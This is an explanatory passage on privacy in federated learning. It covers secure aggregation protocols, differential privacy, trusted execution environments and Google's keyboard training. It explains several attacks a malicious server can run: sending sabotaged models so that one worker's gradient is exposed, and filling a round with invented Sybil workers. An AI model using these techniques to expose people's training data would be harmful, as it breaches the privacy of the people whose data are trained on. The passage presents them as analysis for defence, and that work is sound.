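At the end, the server and any workers colluding with it learn the sum of the honest workers' updates that arrived, but nothing else about those updates that they couldn't calculate from the sum. If fewer than $t$ workers remain, the server and its colluders learn nothing about the honest workers' updates. To prove this, Bonawitz and colleagues show that someone who knew only the sum could produce fake messages that no efficient test could distinguish from the real ones. The protocol doesn't hide which workers took part or dropped out.

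The threshold $t$ determines how many honest workers the sum must include. With 1,000 workers and a malicious server acting alone, $t$ must be at least 501. The sum then contains at least 501 updates, and the protocol tolerates up to 499 dropouts. If the server may collude with up to 333 workers, $t$ must be at least 667. The sum then contains at least 334 honest updates, and the protocol tolerates up to 333 dropouts. Workers who collude without the server learn nothing about anyone else's update, whatever the threshold.

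Against a malicious server, the workers also need a trustworthy registry of one another's public keys, since otherwise the server could invent all of a worker's partners. The guarantee also covers only privacy. A malicious worker can double its real values or send malformed messages that make the others quit, and the protocol has no way to identify it. (Later protocols let a worker prove limited facts about its masked update.)

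### Traffic, computing time and dropouts

Bonawitz and colleagues wanted workers to send at most twice the data they would send without protection. With 1,024 workers and about a million 16-bit parameters, each worker sends 1.73 times as much. Most of the increase comes from lengthening every masked entry to 26 bits, because a sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can be that long. Keys and shares add only about 0.11 to the ratio.

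The overhead from these extra messages grows with the number of workers. With 16,384 workers the ratio rises to 3.62, but it falls to 1.98 if the model has about 17 million parameters.

Dropouts greatly increase the server's work. With 1,000 workers and 100,000 parameters, the 2017 prototype needed about five seconds of server time when everyone reported, three minutes when 10% dropped out and almost seven minutes when 30% did. For every missing worker, the server has to regenerate the mask that worker shared with each survivor. With 100 workers missing, that is 100 × 900, or 90,000 masks. Google's production system lost 6% to 10% of its phones in a normal round, so the three-minute figure is closer to ordinary use than the five-second one.

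### Fewer partners, fewer messages

Most later designs reduce the work by limiting how many others each worker deals with. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) has each worker exchange masks and shares with a small random set of neighbours instead of with everyone. With 10,000 workers, each contacts only 3% of the others, but its update is still summed with at least 5,000 others, even if 5% of workers are corrupt and another 5% drop out. Against an honest-but-curious server, the design could handle a billion workers, with each doing as much work as it would in the 2017 protocol with a thousand.

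According to *SecEmb* (2025), the server's computation for $n$ workers and $l$ parameters grows as about $n^2l$ in the 2017 protocol, but only about $nl\log n$ in the protocol with neighbours. *DisAgg* (2026) reports a similar improvement in the server's communication, from $n^2$ to $n\log n$, excluding the updates themselves.

The network of neighbours has to stay connected after dropouts and corrupt workers are removed. If it splits in two, the masks cancel within each part, and the server can learn two smaller sums instead of one. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) points out that the version of Bell and colleagues' protocol for malicious servers permits such a split, for example with 5,000 workers when 20% are corrupt and 20% drop out.

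Flamingo mainly removes the need to repeat the setup in every training round. The earlier protocols can't safely reuse their secrets across rounds. If a worker drops out, the server rebuilds that worker's private key and can then calculate all of the worker's pairwise masks. If the worker returned with the same key, only its own mask would protect its update, and the server can remove that mask from the update of every worker that reports.

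In Flamingo, each pair of workers keeps a long-term secret and derives a new seed from it for every round. Workers encrypt these seeds and attach them to their masked updates. A small committee of workers, the decryptors, jointly holds the decryption key and helps the server recover only the seeds it needs for that round. The other workers each send one message and can then leave.

A sum takes three round trips between server and workers instead of six, and two of the three involve only the decryptors. In a simulated network with 1,000 workers, Flamingo completed ten sums three times faster than Bell and colleagues' protocol. Training a small classifier of handwritten characters took about 40 minutes, about 1.4 times as long as training without protection, instead of three and a half hours. Converting the decimals to whole numbers did not measurably affect accuracy.

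Flamingo requires the list of all possible workers to be fixed before training starts, and everyone needs a key registry and the same trusted random seed. Twice the share of decryptors that drop out, plus the share that are malicious, must be less than one third. For example, if 5 out of 60 decryptors drop out, at most 9 may be malicious.

Two newer protocols, *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) and Willow (presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2025), need only one message from each worker per sum and no setup for each round. Willow also lets workers come and go, so it doesn't need Flamingo's fixed list. It relies on an extra committee to check that the server combined the messages correctly. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this committee's work.

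Researchers don't entirely agree on how well these one-message designs restrain the server. In September 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research announced TACITA, a protocol meant to stop the server from manipulating the aggregation (IACR, 2025). Its designers say that both OPA and Willow allow this. The disagreement over Willow may be about whether a protocol should leave checks against manipulation to a separate committee.

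The method with the least overhead in the *SecEmb* comparison uses two servers instead of masks between workers. A worker with the value 5 might send 38 to one server and −33 to the other. Each server adds up what it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of all the workers' updates. This takes one round of communication and almost no extra computation, but the two operators can read every update if they combine their records.

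### What the total still reveals

All of these protocols are designed to reveal the total, so they can't protect anything that can be inferred from it. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that with a keyboard model, the server may learn that someone in the group typed a particular word, but not who.

Larger groups hide each worker's update better, but they don't protect all information equally. Ma and colleagues cite a finding by Elkordy and colleagues that the leakage falls linearly with the number of workers. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who used protected updates to work out the proportions of different labels in the workers' combined training data. Rare words are harder to hide. In many models' embedding tables, if only one worker typed a word, that word's row in the total comes entirely from that worker, however many other workers are added who never typed it. The usual remedy is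 for workers to add random noise before the server calculates the total, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Comparing totals from several rounds

The guarantee also covers only one sum at a time. Suppose the three workers from the first example take part in pairs over three rounds, and their values stay the same. The server sees totals of 12 for workers 1 and 2, 14 for workers 1 and 3, and 16 for workers 2 and 3. Adding these and halving the result gives 21 for all three workers, so the server can work out that worker 3's value is 21 − 12 = 9, even though every round followed the protocol.

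*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So and Güler, 2021) shows that this is a general problem when the server picks workers at random. The number of rounds needed to expose individual models grows only in proportion to the number of workers. The paper proposes choosing workers in a structured way instead. For example, if workers 1 and 2 always take part together or not at all, no arithmetic on the totals can separate their updates. A dropout could still break up such a group, and the workers would need some assurance that the server followed the schedule.

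In real training, a worker's update changes from round to round because the model does. According to *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021), an attack of this kind by Lam and colleagues worked only if the server kept sending the same model, knew who took part in each round, and could rely on workers to train on the same data every time. A hospital that takes part every week with much the same records comes closer to meeting these conditions than a phone that joins once.

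### Sending different models to different workers

Pasquini and colleagues found a faster attack that needs only one round and works with any number of workers. A malicious server can't read the workers' updates, but it chooses the model they use to calculate those updates. It can therefore send the real model to one target and a sabotaged model to everyone else.

The sabotage uses units that switch off when their input is zero or negative, which makes their gradient zero. If the server sets a unit's weights to zero and its bias to a negative number, the unit stays off for any data. A network full of such units produces an update of zeros, except for a small set of numbers in the last layer that the attacker can ignore. The protocol correctly adds hundreds of these zero updates to the target's real gradient, so the server receives that gradient exactly. Better cryptography inside the protocol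 would not help, because even a perfect protocol would return the same sum.

The other workers can detect this crude version because honest training almost never produces an all-zero gradient. If they refuse to continue, too few workers remain to remove the masks, and the server gets nothing.

A second version of the attack is much harder to notice. The server changes the target's model so that two chosen parameters have a nonzero gradient only if a particular photo is in the batch. It disables the same two parameters in everyone else's model and leaves the rest of each model working normally. The server can then tell from the total for those two parameters whether the target trained on the photo. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with three sets of photos. The attack was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 and never missed a photo that was in the batch,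 though similar photos sometimes caused false alarms. The server needs the photo and a collection of other images of the same general kind.

One remedy is for workers to sign and exchange fingerprints of the model they received, and stop if any differ. This can add another exchange of messages to a round. A neater solution is to make the masks depend on the model as well as the seed. Suppose worker 3 receives a different model from the other two, and its masks with them are 11 and 2 instead of 4 and −6. Leaving aside the workers' own masks, it sends 9 − 11 − 2 = −4. The server adds this to 29 and −19 and gets 6, from which it can learn nothing useful about any of the three values. Ma and colleagues say that Flamingo can include this fix with no extra overhead.

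Both remedies need the registry of public keys, and neither stops the server from sending the same malicious model to everyone. The server could still plant the photo test in that model and learn that someone in the round had the photo, but the total would no longer show who. The remedies also don't suit asynchronous training, in which workers report whenever they finish and may hold different versions of the model even when the server is honest. Pasquini and colleagues left an efficient solution for that case as an open problem.

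## What anonymity means, and how either side can invent workers

Secure aggregation hides what each worker reports, but not who took part. In their 2019 description of Google's system, Bonawitz and colleagues wrote, "We want devices to participate in FL [federated learning] anonymously." If every update came with an account name, anything that leaked from it would be linked to a particular person. But when nobody knows who the workers are, one attacker can pose as hundreds of them, and so can a dishonest server.

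### Anonymity and its neighbours

Suppose a company trains a model on smartwatch readings from people with a certain illness, and Anna is one of them. Four properties could protect her.

| Property | What an observer can't find out | What an observer may still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of data | What Anna's readings are | That Anna took part |
| Anonymity | Whether Anna took part | What the readings in an update are |
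| Pseudonymity | That "worker 4711" is Anna | Everything worker 4711 sent, in every round |
| Unlinkability | Whether two updates came from the same watch | That some watch sent each of them |

Anonymity is fragile without secrecy, because a readable update can identify its sender. One of the reconstruction attacks described earlier recovered a street address and telephone numbers. A pseudonym also gets weaker over time, since each round adds clues. A single clue that identifies Anna exposes everything else sent under the same name.

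Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, in *AnoFel* (2025), define anonymity exactly, by means of a game. The attacker picks two honest workers, say Anna and Ben, and a secret coin toss decides which of them trains. The attacker may control the server and all the other workers, and sees every public message and the updated model. It then guesses who trained. The system is anonymous if, for every feasible attacker,

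$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}]\le\tfrac12+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ becomes negligible as the cryptographic keys get longer. With $u$ candidates instead of two, a blind guess is right with probability $1/u$. These candidates are called the anonymity set. The game also requires at least two honest workers in every round. If Anna were the only one, the attacker could subtract everyone else's updates from the total and be left with hers.

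Google's phones are anonymous in a weaker sense. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), which describes the training of Google's keyboard, the server discards each phone's internet address and security token before it combines the updates, and its logs contain no lasting device identifiers. The server still receives the address and token, so the phone's anonymity depends on the operator discarding them.

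### Hiding that a worker took part

Taking part can be sensitive even if the data stay secret. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi mention research that used fitness trackers to monitor sleep in patients with neurocognitive disorders, and a study of heart health among sexual minority adults. Anyone who learns that a person joined one of these studies has learned something private about them.

Their system, AnoFel, hides both registration and training:

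1. A certifier, such as a hospital or the maker of the watch, signs a fingerprint of the worker's data together with the worker's public key.
2. The worker posts a sealed record of both on a public board, with a zero-knowledge proof that one of the listed certifiers signed them. The proof doesn't reveal which one, since the name of a cancer clinic would give too much away.
3. In each round, the worker reads the current model from the board, trains it and encrypts the update. It posts the update under a new signing key, with a proof that the sender is one of the registered workers.
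4. A committee adds up the encrypted updates, adds noise, and jointly decrypts only the total.

Because everyone reads the model from the same board, the server can't send a sabotaged version to one target.

In a test of AnoFel with 512 workers on an image-recognition task, registration took each worker less than three seconds. A round took eight seconds, and encryption and proofs accounted for 46% of that. But Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi ran the cryptography on a workstation with 64 threads and the training on a separate graphics processor, so a phone would take much longer. They also simulated the board on the same machine, which leaves out the delays of a real one. Encryption made an update for a model with 832,000 parameters almost 80 times larger, increasing it from 1.6 to 124 megabytes. The 2017 secure aggregation protocol less than doubled the size of an update in its main example. Each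 AnoFel committee member needed more than eight minutes per round.

AnoFel also requires trust in new parties. The certifiers must vouch only for genuine data, and if enough committee members collude, they can decrypt individual updates. The definition of anonymity doesn't cover network traffic, so an internet provider might notice that Anna's watch connected to the board. To prevent this, the watches would need an anonymous network, and any watch that sat out a round would have to send dummy messages.

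### What the server gives up

Suppose a worker sends a corrupted update on Monday. If the worker is a named hospital, the server's operator can bar it from future rounds or sue it. If updates are anonymous and unlinkable, the operator can still discard Monday's update if it looks wrong, but won't recognize the same worker when it returns on Tuesday. The WhiteCloak system aims to exclude cheating workers without identifying them.

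The operator also can't easily count workers. In AnoFel's basic design, each update has a new key and a tag that the worker calculates from this key and a long-term secret. If a worker posted ten updates in one round, they would look like updates from ten workers. The design assumes that registered workers follow the rules during training.

One fix would be to calculate the tag from the secret and the round number. All ten updates would then have the same tag, and the committee could accept only one of them. The worker's tag would change in the next round, so nobody could link the worker's updates across the two rounds. But because this method counts secrets rather than people, someone who obtained ten certified keys would still count as ten workers.

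### Douceur's Sybil argument

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, gives the standard argument for why this is so hard to prevent. It distinguishes between an entity, such as a phone, and an identity, which is what the phone presents to others. A public key works well as an identity because only its owner can produce signatures that match it, but a single computer can generate thousands of keys.

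A server has three possible sources of information about whether two identities belong to different entities: a trusted authority, its own tests, and reports from other participants. Douceur examines the case where there is no trusted authority.

The server's own tests have to require something that one entity couldn't do alone. Suppose the server gives every phone a different puzzle that takes a cheap phone a minute to solve. A computer 1,000 times as fast could solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass as 1,000 phones. The server can't make the puzzles harder without shutting out the cheap phones.

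The server would also have to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker could use one computer to solve puzzle after puzzle, registering as a new worker each time. Phones normally train only when they are idle and charging, so the server could never test them all at once.

An attacker can still invent workers when the server relies on other participants to vouch for newcomers. Suppose the server accepts any newcomer that 50 accepted workers vouch for. An attacker that already has 50 accepted identities can vouch for an unlimited number of invented ones. Even an attacker with a single weak phone can get multiple identities accepted if the honest workers test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest workers, it can present a new identity to each group of 50 in turn and end up with 20 accepted identities.

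Without an authority, the defence therefore works only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test each other simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considers this unrealistic for a large system. The proofs are a few lines each, and the model makes defence easier by assuming that every message arrives and no attacker can block one.

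Anonymity is still possible. An authority could give each person one credential, and a zero-knowledge proof could let that person use it without revealing whose it is. Someone still has to check that applicants are real, distinct people before issuing the credentials.

### What an admission gate adds

An admission gate makes it harder to create identities by requiring a payment, a real device or an issuer's approval.

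Requiring workers to pay money or do some computation before they join doesn't require anyone to check who they are. However, it favours whoever has the most money or computing power. If a phone owner is worried about the server, that is probably the company that runs the server.

A device check ties each worker to a piece of hardware. Google's 2019 system used remote attestation to check that the phone and its software were genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address "content farms", which could steer a model with large numbers of genuine phones. A device check also relies implicitly on an authority. Douceur points out that systems using keys built into hardware depend on the company that vouches for those keys.

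In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested a gate with an issuer. They divided records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. Then they added fake hospitals. They scored the model on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

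Without an attack, plain averaging scored about 0.87. Two fake workers that sent the same random numbers reduced this to 0.83, and five reduced it to 0.57. Taking the median of each parameter instead of the average gave 0.89 with five fakes. With ten fakes, half of all participants, the score fell to 0.50.

Another defence, FoolsGold, gives little weight to workers whose past updates are too similar. It still scored 0.89 when identical fakes made up 60% of the participants. But when five fakes each added their own random variation, the score fell to 0.46, because the fakes' updates were now less alike than the honest hospitals'. FoolsGold also has to link each worker's updates from round to round, so it wouldn't work with unlinkable updates.

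With the gate, an issuer such as a licensing board approves each hospital's key. Before sending an update to the server, a hospital records the update's fingerprint on a blockchain, where a program accepts entries only from approved keys. The program rejected all 15,785 attempts by fakes during training. The score stayed at about 0.87 however many fakes there were, as expected, since the server never used a fake's update.

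The gate gave no protection against approved hospitals. When the two largest trained with deaths labeled as survivals and vice versa, the score fell to about 0.2 in two of three runs. Combining the gate with the median kept it at 0.89. Tertulino and colleagues estimate that the blockchain entries for a ten-hospital round would cost about $28 on Ethereum's main network and $0.14 on a network built on top of it.

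Everyone now has to trust the issuer, because a dishonest or hacked issuer could approve any number of invented hospitals. The hospitals also have to trust the server to average all the accepted updates and no others. With this gate, the hospitals also lose their anonymity, because the blockchain publicly records which key took part in each round and the issuer knows which hospital owns each key.

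### A round full of invented workers

Anonymity can harm workers too, because a worker can't tell whether the others in its round are real. In the earlier example of secure aggregation, worker 1 holds the value 5. Suppose the server's operator has invented workers 2 and 3, and both report zero. If we keep the same pairwise masks and ignore the workers' own masks, the three send 29, −26 and 2. The total is 5, which is worker 1's value. The cryptography has still worked correctly, because the protocol reveals the sum of the honest workers' updates and worker 1 is the only honest worker.

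*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a full attack. The operator adds fake workers, puts them in the same round as the target, and alters the model so that the target's gradients reveal more. An ordinary server can do all three. The fakes can be a tiny fraction of all workers, since the operator decides who takes part in each round. If the operator behaves honestly in most other rounds, the attack is hard to notice and the final model is still useful.

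A company could realistically add its own devices to the training. For a research project, Google researchers once placed 189 devices of their own in the training of the company's keyboard, alongside real users. A typical round in Google's 2019 system had a few hundred phones. Boenisch and colleagues add that a small group of employees might be able to carry out the attack on their own, since two or three are often enough to approve a change to a company's code.

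The attack still works, though less well, if some of the other workers are real. Boenisch and colleagues tested it on rounds of 50 workers, each with 20 small photos. When the target was the only real worker, they could isolate 87% of its photos according to their table, or 95% according to their text. In the table, the share falls to 40% with ten real workers and 13% with 30. With 40, they could isolate none. The recovered photos were noisy because each real worker, unlike the fakes, had added its share of the random noise meant to protect the group.

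Some of the defences from the previous section don't help here. Workers can check that they all received the same model, but the fakes can receive that model too and still report zero. The registry of public keys, which Pasquini and colleagues treat as the protection against Sybil attacks, helps only if someone independent of the server decides who gets on it. Google runs the server and also develops Android, so phone owners who relied on Android's device check to protect them from the server would still be trusting Google.

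The operator might not even need to invent workers. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey by Kairouz and colleagues, points out that the operator could fill a round with real devices that had already been compromised. The survey suggests that phones with suitable hardware could check each other's software directly.

In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Google engineers Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe the same attack with simulated users who all hold zero, and say that secure aggregation doesn't protect against it. Their newer system is meant to let a phone's owner verify that there will be enough noise even if every other participant is fake.

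*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) goes further and concludes that secure aggregation is unnecessary, because workers must trust either the server or a third party anyway. This seems too strong. With secure aggregation, an intruder who can read the server's memory but can't enrol workers or choose who takes part still learns only the total.

### Ten phones, a reset phone and an unfamiliar name

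A device check counts a person who trains on ten phones as ten workers, while a check on people counts that person as one. The difference matters even if the owner is honest. Eichner and colleagues note that protecting each device amounts to protecting each user only if the user has a single device. Similarly, two honest phones in a round satisfy AnoFel's anonymity condition, but if both belong to Anna, they don't hide that she took part. If the owner is dishonest, the ten phones are a small Sybil attack, and a device check would let them all in.

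After its owner resets it, a phone is the same entity but may have a new identity. Google's newer system keeps a log on each phone of the tasks that phone has contributed to, which can be used to limit the phone to, say, one contribution every 24 hours. The server can enforce this limit without recording who took part. But if a reset erases the log, the phone can contribute again the same day. An identifier that survived resets would prevent this, but it would also let the server link all of the phone's updates.

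A worker can also have a name that tells the others very little. Suppose a group of hospitals receives weekly updates from a "Northside Clinic", always signed with the same key. The server's operator can record the clinic's conduct and exclude it if it cheats. However, the signature doesn't show that the clinic exists, or that its owner doesn't also control three other members. Douceur observed that most earlier research on electronic identities had dealt with whether they last and resist forgery, and had paid less attention to whether different identities belong to different parties. If nobody checks new members, Northside's owner can cheat, be excluded, and rejoin the following week under another name.

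## Adding noise, and proving that the server adds it

If all the other workers in a round are fake, secure aggregation reveals the one real worker's update to the server. Random noise in the total can still hide that update if enough is reliably added. Differential privacy is the standard way to work out how much is enough. Getting a server to prove that it added the noise is a newer problem, and Google's solution depends on special hardware.

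### Limiting one worker's influence

Differential privacy limits how much one worker's data can change the probability of any result. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ in one worker's contribution. In the version used by Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, one collection contains the contribution and the other has zeros in its place. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set $T$ of possible results,

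$$\Pr[M(D)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in T]+\delta.$$

Suppose an insurer studies a model trained on smartwatch data and tries to tell whether Anna took part. If she didn't, the insurer has a 10% chance of concluding that she did. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so if she did take part, the insurer's chance of reaching that conclusion is at most 16.5% plus $\delta$. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance, such as one in a million, for cases in which the limit fails.

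The limit holds whatever method the insurer uses and whatever else it knows about Anna, so it covers both reconstruction and membership inference. It doesn't stop the insurer from learning general facts. If the insurer learns from the model that the illness usually disturbs sleep, it can apply this to anyone it knows to be ill, whether or not they took part.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Zhang, Nakada and Zhang, 2024) lists two properties that make the definition practical. First, no later calculation on a private result can weaken its guarantee. Second, the privacy losses from separate results add up, so two releases with $\varepsilon=0.5$ are together private with $\varepsilon=1$ at worst. Since training can release a new model every round, engineers set a privacy budget, which limits the total loss for the whole run, and add enough noise to stay within it.

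Noise can hide a contribution only if the contribution has a maximum size. Each update is therefore clipped, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit $\zeta$:

$$g\leftarrow \min\!\left(1,\frac{\zeta}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)g.$$

With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). One worker can now change the total by at most 1. The usual recipe then adds bell-curve noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

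$$\sigma=\frac{\zeta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

For $\zeta=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, $\sigma$ is about 10.6. That is a lot of noise for one update, but it shrinks to about 0.011 per parameter in the average of 1,000 updates. The noise affects larger models more, because every extra parameter gets its own noise while the limit on the length of the whole update stays the same. Clipping also limits how far a hostile worker can push the total, though the noise makes bad updates harder to detect.

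### Three places to add the noise

Let $s$ be the noise needed to protect one worker. The table compares three ways to add it when 1,000 workers take part.

| Who adds the noise | Noise in the total | What a worker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker adds $s$ | About $32s$ | Only its own device |
| Each worker adds a share, about $0.03s$ | $s$ | Secure aggregation, and the other workers to add their shares |
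| The server adds $s$ once | $s$ | The server to add it and not to misuse the original updates |

When each worker adds independent noise, the noise partly cancels, so its combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of workers. For 1,000 workers, it is about 32 times that of one worker's noise. The average of all the updates would need a million workers to be as accurate as it is with 1,000 when the server adds the noise.

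Zhang and colleagues study machines that must each make their own messages private before sending them to an untrusted server, which then estimates an average with many entries. They prove that the estimate cannot be accurate when the number of entries is comparable to or greater than the number of data points, even if most entries of the true average are zero. They also show that accurate estimates are possible with a trusted server in a related problem, linear regression.

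Shares of noise protect a worker only if the other workers add theirs. If half of the 1,000 workers leave out their shares, the noise falls to about $0.7s$. If the server's operator has invented 999 of the workers, only the real worker's share remains, about $0.03s$.

Noise from the server gives a worker the full guarantee even if all the other workers are fake. Suppose the worker holds the value 5, the fake workers report zero, and the clipping limit is 10. With the settings above, the noise has a standard deviation of 106, so the noisy total looks much the same whether the true total is 5 or 0. But an operator who invents 999 workers is unlikely to add the noise honestly. As Eichner and colleagues point out, the protection is useful only if the worker can verify that the server will add the noise.

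A server can also make noise from different rounds partly cancel. Suppose it adds a random number $z_1$ in the first round and $z_2-0.5z_1$ in the second. After both rounds, the model contains $0.5z_1+z_2$ instead of $z_1+z_2$. If each worker takes part only once, the server must make both random numbers about 12% larger to keep the same privacy guarantee. The total noise then has a standard deviation of 1.25, compared with 1.41 for independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each round. If workers could take part in both rounds, the benefit would disappear.

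Google trains its keyboard models with a method of this kind, called DP-FTRL. The server has to store its earlier noise and record which phones took part when. This makes training more accurate, but it also gives a dishonest operator more to tamper with.

### Memory that the machine's operator can't read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. AMD's version for servers, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. A cloud company's control software normally has complete access to the virtual machines it manages. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains how the chip removes most of that access, though the operator can still switch the machine off. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's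 memory with a key that the control software never gets, and detects attempts to replace or rearrange the contents.

This would be little use to a phone's owner without remote attestation, which lets a distant device check what is running inside:

1. When the virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the chip calculates a fingerprint of its initial contents.
2. That processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the version of the chip's own software, and data supplied by the program, such as a public key. The signing key comes from a secret built into the chip during manufacture.
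3. The distant device checks the signature against AMD's certificates, which shows that the report came from a genuine chip.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of programs it is willing to trust. If one matches, it encrypts its data with the public key in the report.

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy. The chip will accurately report the fingerprint even of a program that contains a back door. For attestation to be useful to outsiders, the developer also has to publish the source code and a way to build exactly the same program from it, so that anyone can check that the fingerprints match.

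### From the phone to the noised model

Eichner and colleagues designed a system around these tools in 2024. Daly and colleagues describe a version that Google now uses to train keyboard models, on AMD and Intel chips. Google announced it in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. Google runs a key service inside a group of TEEs. The service creates pairs of public and private keys and keeps the private ones inside.
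2. A phone selects the data for a training task. It downloads a public key, an attestation report for the key service, and an access policy. The policy contains the exact training program and the fingerprints of the software allowed to run it.
3. The phone checks the report. It also checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and the policy.
4. The phone encrypts its data, ties them to the policy so that nobody can substitute another, and uploads them to ordinary storage.
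5. Later, Google starts the training program in another TEE. The key service checks that TEE's attestation against the policy and provides the decryption keys only if they match.
6. The program decrypts the data, trains the model on them, and adds the noise. It can pass some of the work to other TEEs after checking their attestation too.
7. The program releases the noised model. Everything else leaves the TEEs only in encrypted form.

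Entries can be added to the public log, but none can be removed unnoticed. An independent non-profit runs the log that Eichner and colleagues describe. Phones reject any policy that isn't in the log, so outsiders, even without a phone of their own, can find every program that might process the phones' data. Meta's earlier Papaya system also combined updates inside TEEs, but outsiders couldn't verify it in this way.

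Google can keep parts of a program secret, such as the design of the model. The program can still be differentially private if the secret code handles one person's data at a time and public code then clips each result and adds the noise. The public code also has to erase the secret code's memory between people. Otherwise the secret code could save Anna's data and return it in place of everyone else's, and the noise meant to hide one contribution would be too small to hide thousands of copies.

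Users still have to trust Google to some extent, even if the hardware works perfectly. Somebody has to read the published programs and notice if one adds too little noise. Phones could require approval from an independent auditor as well as Google, but Eichner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the production system didn't yet use this option. Google also publishes its code for the phone's own checks, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the apps containing that code may be proprietary, or built in a way that outsiders can't reproduce. TEEs are not widely available on phones, so the phone's owner can't get the same kind of proof about the phone that the phone gets about the server.

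### Preventing a second run

An operator who could run an approved program repeatedly could remove the noise. Averaging the results of 100 runs with fresh noise would cut it to a tenth. Reusing the same noise would be worse, because the operator could run the program once with Anna's data and once without, then subtract one result from the other.

The key service therefore keeps a record of what each program has already done. A program can release a result only if the key service updates this record at the same moment. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, saves its progress after each round and releases a model every ten rounds. If the machine fails during round 206, a replacement can continue from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't go back further, because repeating round 200 would release a second model with different noise.

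In the 2024 design, the record and the private keys have the same lifetime. An operator who restarts the key service to erase the record also destroys the keys, so nobody can read the uploads any more.

The keys also expire after a set time, but this protection is weaker because TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. Once the phones have uploaded their data, the operator could supply an out-of-date time and keep the data readable for longer than promised. Daly and colleagues say only that the system enforces the limit "on a best-effort basis".

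### Results on Google's keyboard

The new system reaches many more phones. For a Japanese keyboard model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally. The old system reached 8.5 million phones in 38 days and favoured those that were often available, or available at unpopular times. Phones in the new system also rarely failed to finish, because encrypting some data is much less work than training a model.

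Because the program collects all the data first, it can also plan when to use each upload. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on an English model after 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 contributions per round. The last row shows the noise, relative to the clipping limit, that each system needs for the same level of privacy.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds any phone could contribute to | 8 | 3 |
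| Fewest rounds between contributions from one phone | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise needed | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system had 11.8 million uploads for this model. Training took 5,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions, or 32.5 million in all, so the program had to use each upload about 2.75 times on average, and the maximum number of uses per upload could not be lower than three. The reduction in noise therefore comes from better planning, while the hardware makes it acceptable for the server to hold everyone's data at once.

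In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, Daly and colleagues compared the best new English model with the one already in use. People typed equally fast with both and corrected the suggestions about equally often. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. Its privacy budget was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old model, measured in zCDP, a version of differential privacy suited to adding up privacy losses over many rounds. Smaller numbers mean better protection.

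A threefold reduction is substantial, but the formal guarantee is still fairly loose. With $\delta$ at one in a million, the standard conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.7 for 0.215 and about 6.6 for 0.641. With the new model, an insurer with a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that Anna took part could have up to a 39% chance of rightly concluding it. This is a worst-case limit, and real attacks may be far less accurate.

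The models are also small. The largest Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, and the experiments used as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues say much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected system and faster communication between machines.

### When the training data leave the phone

Federated learning began as a way to keep training data out of the data centre, but in Google's new system, phones upload their data there in encrypted form. The 2024 design for this system, by Eichner and colleagues, could keep the training on the phones and use TEEs to combine the updates. A 2025 revision added the option of training on the server too.

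In 2024, Google researchers also proposed a new definition of federated learning, which Daly and colleagues repeat. Participants must keep full control over their data, which programs may use the data, and how those programs anonymise the results. The definition doesn't restrict where the data are kept.

There are good reasons for the change. Keeping data on a phone never guaranteed privacy, and owners couldn't check what the server did. Messages may well be safer if a phone uploads them encrypted to a program that can release only a noised model than if it keeps them and sends a readable update. Google also no longer has to trust millions of phones to run the training correctly, although the phones can still supply false data.

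But an intruder who gets into a server that uses secure aggregation sees only totals, while someone who breaks the TEEs in the new system may be able to read the actual training text from millions of phones for as long as the keys last. Daly and colleagues give an example in which the keys last 30 days.

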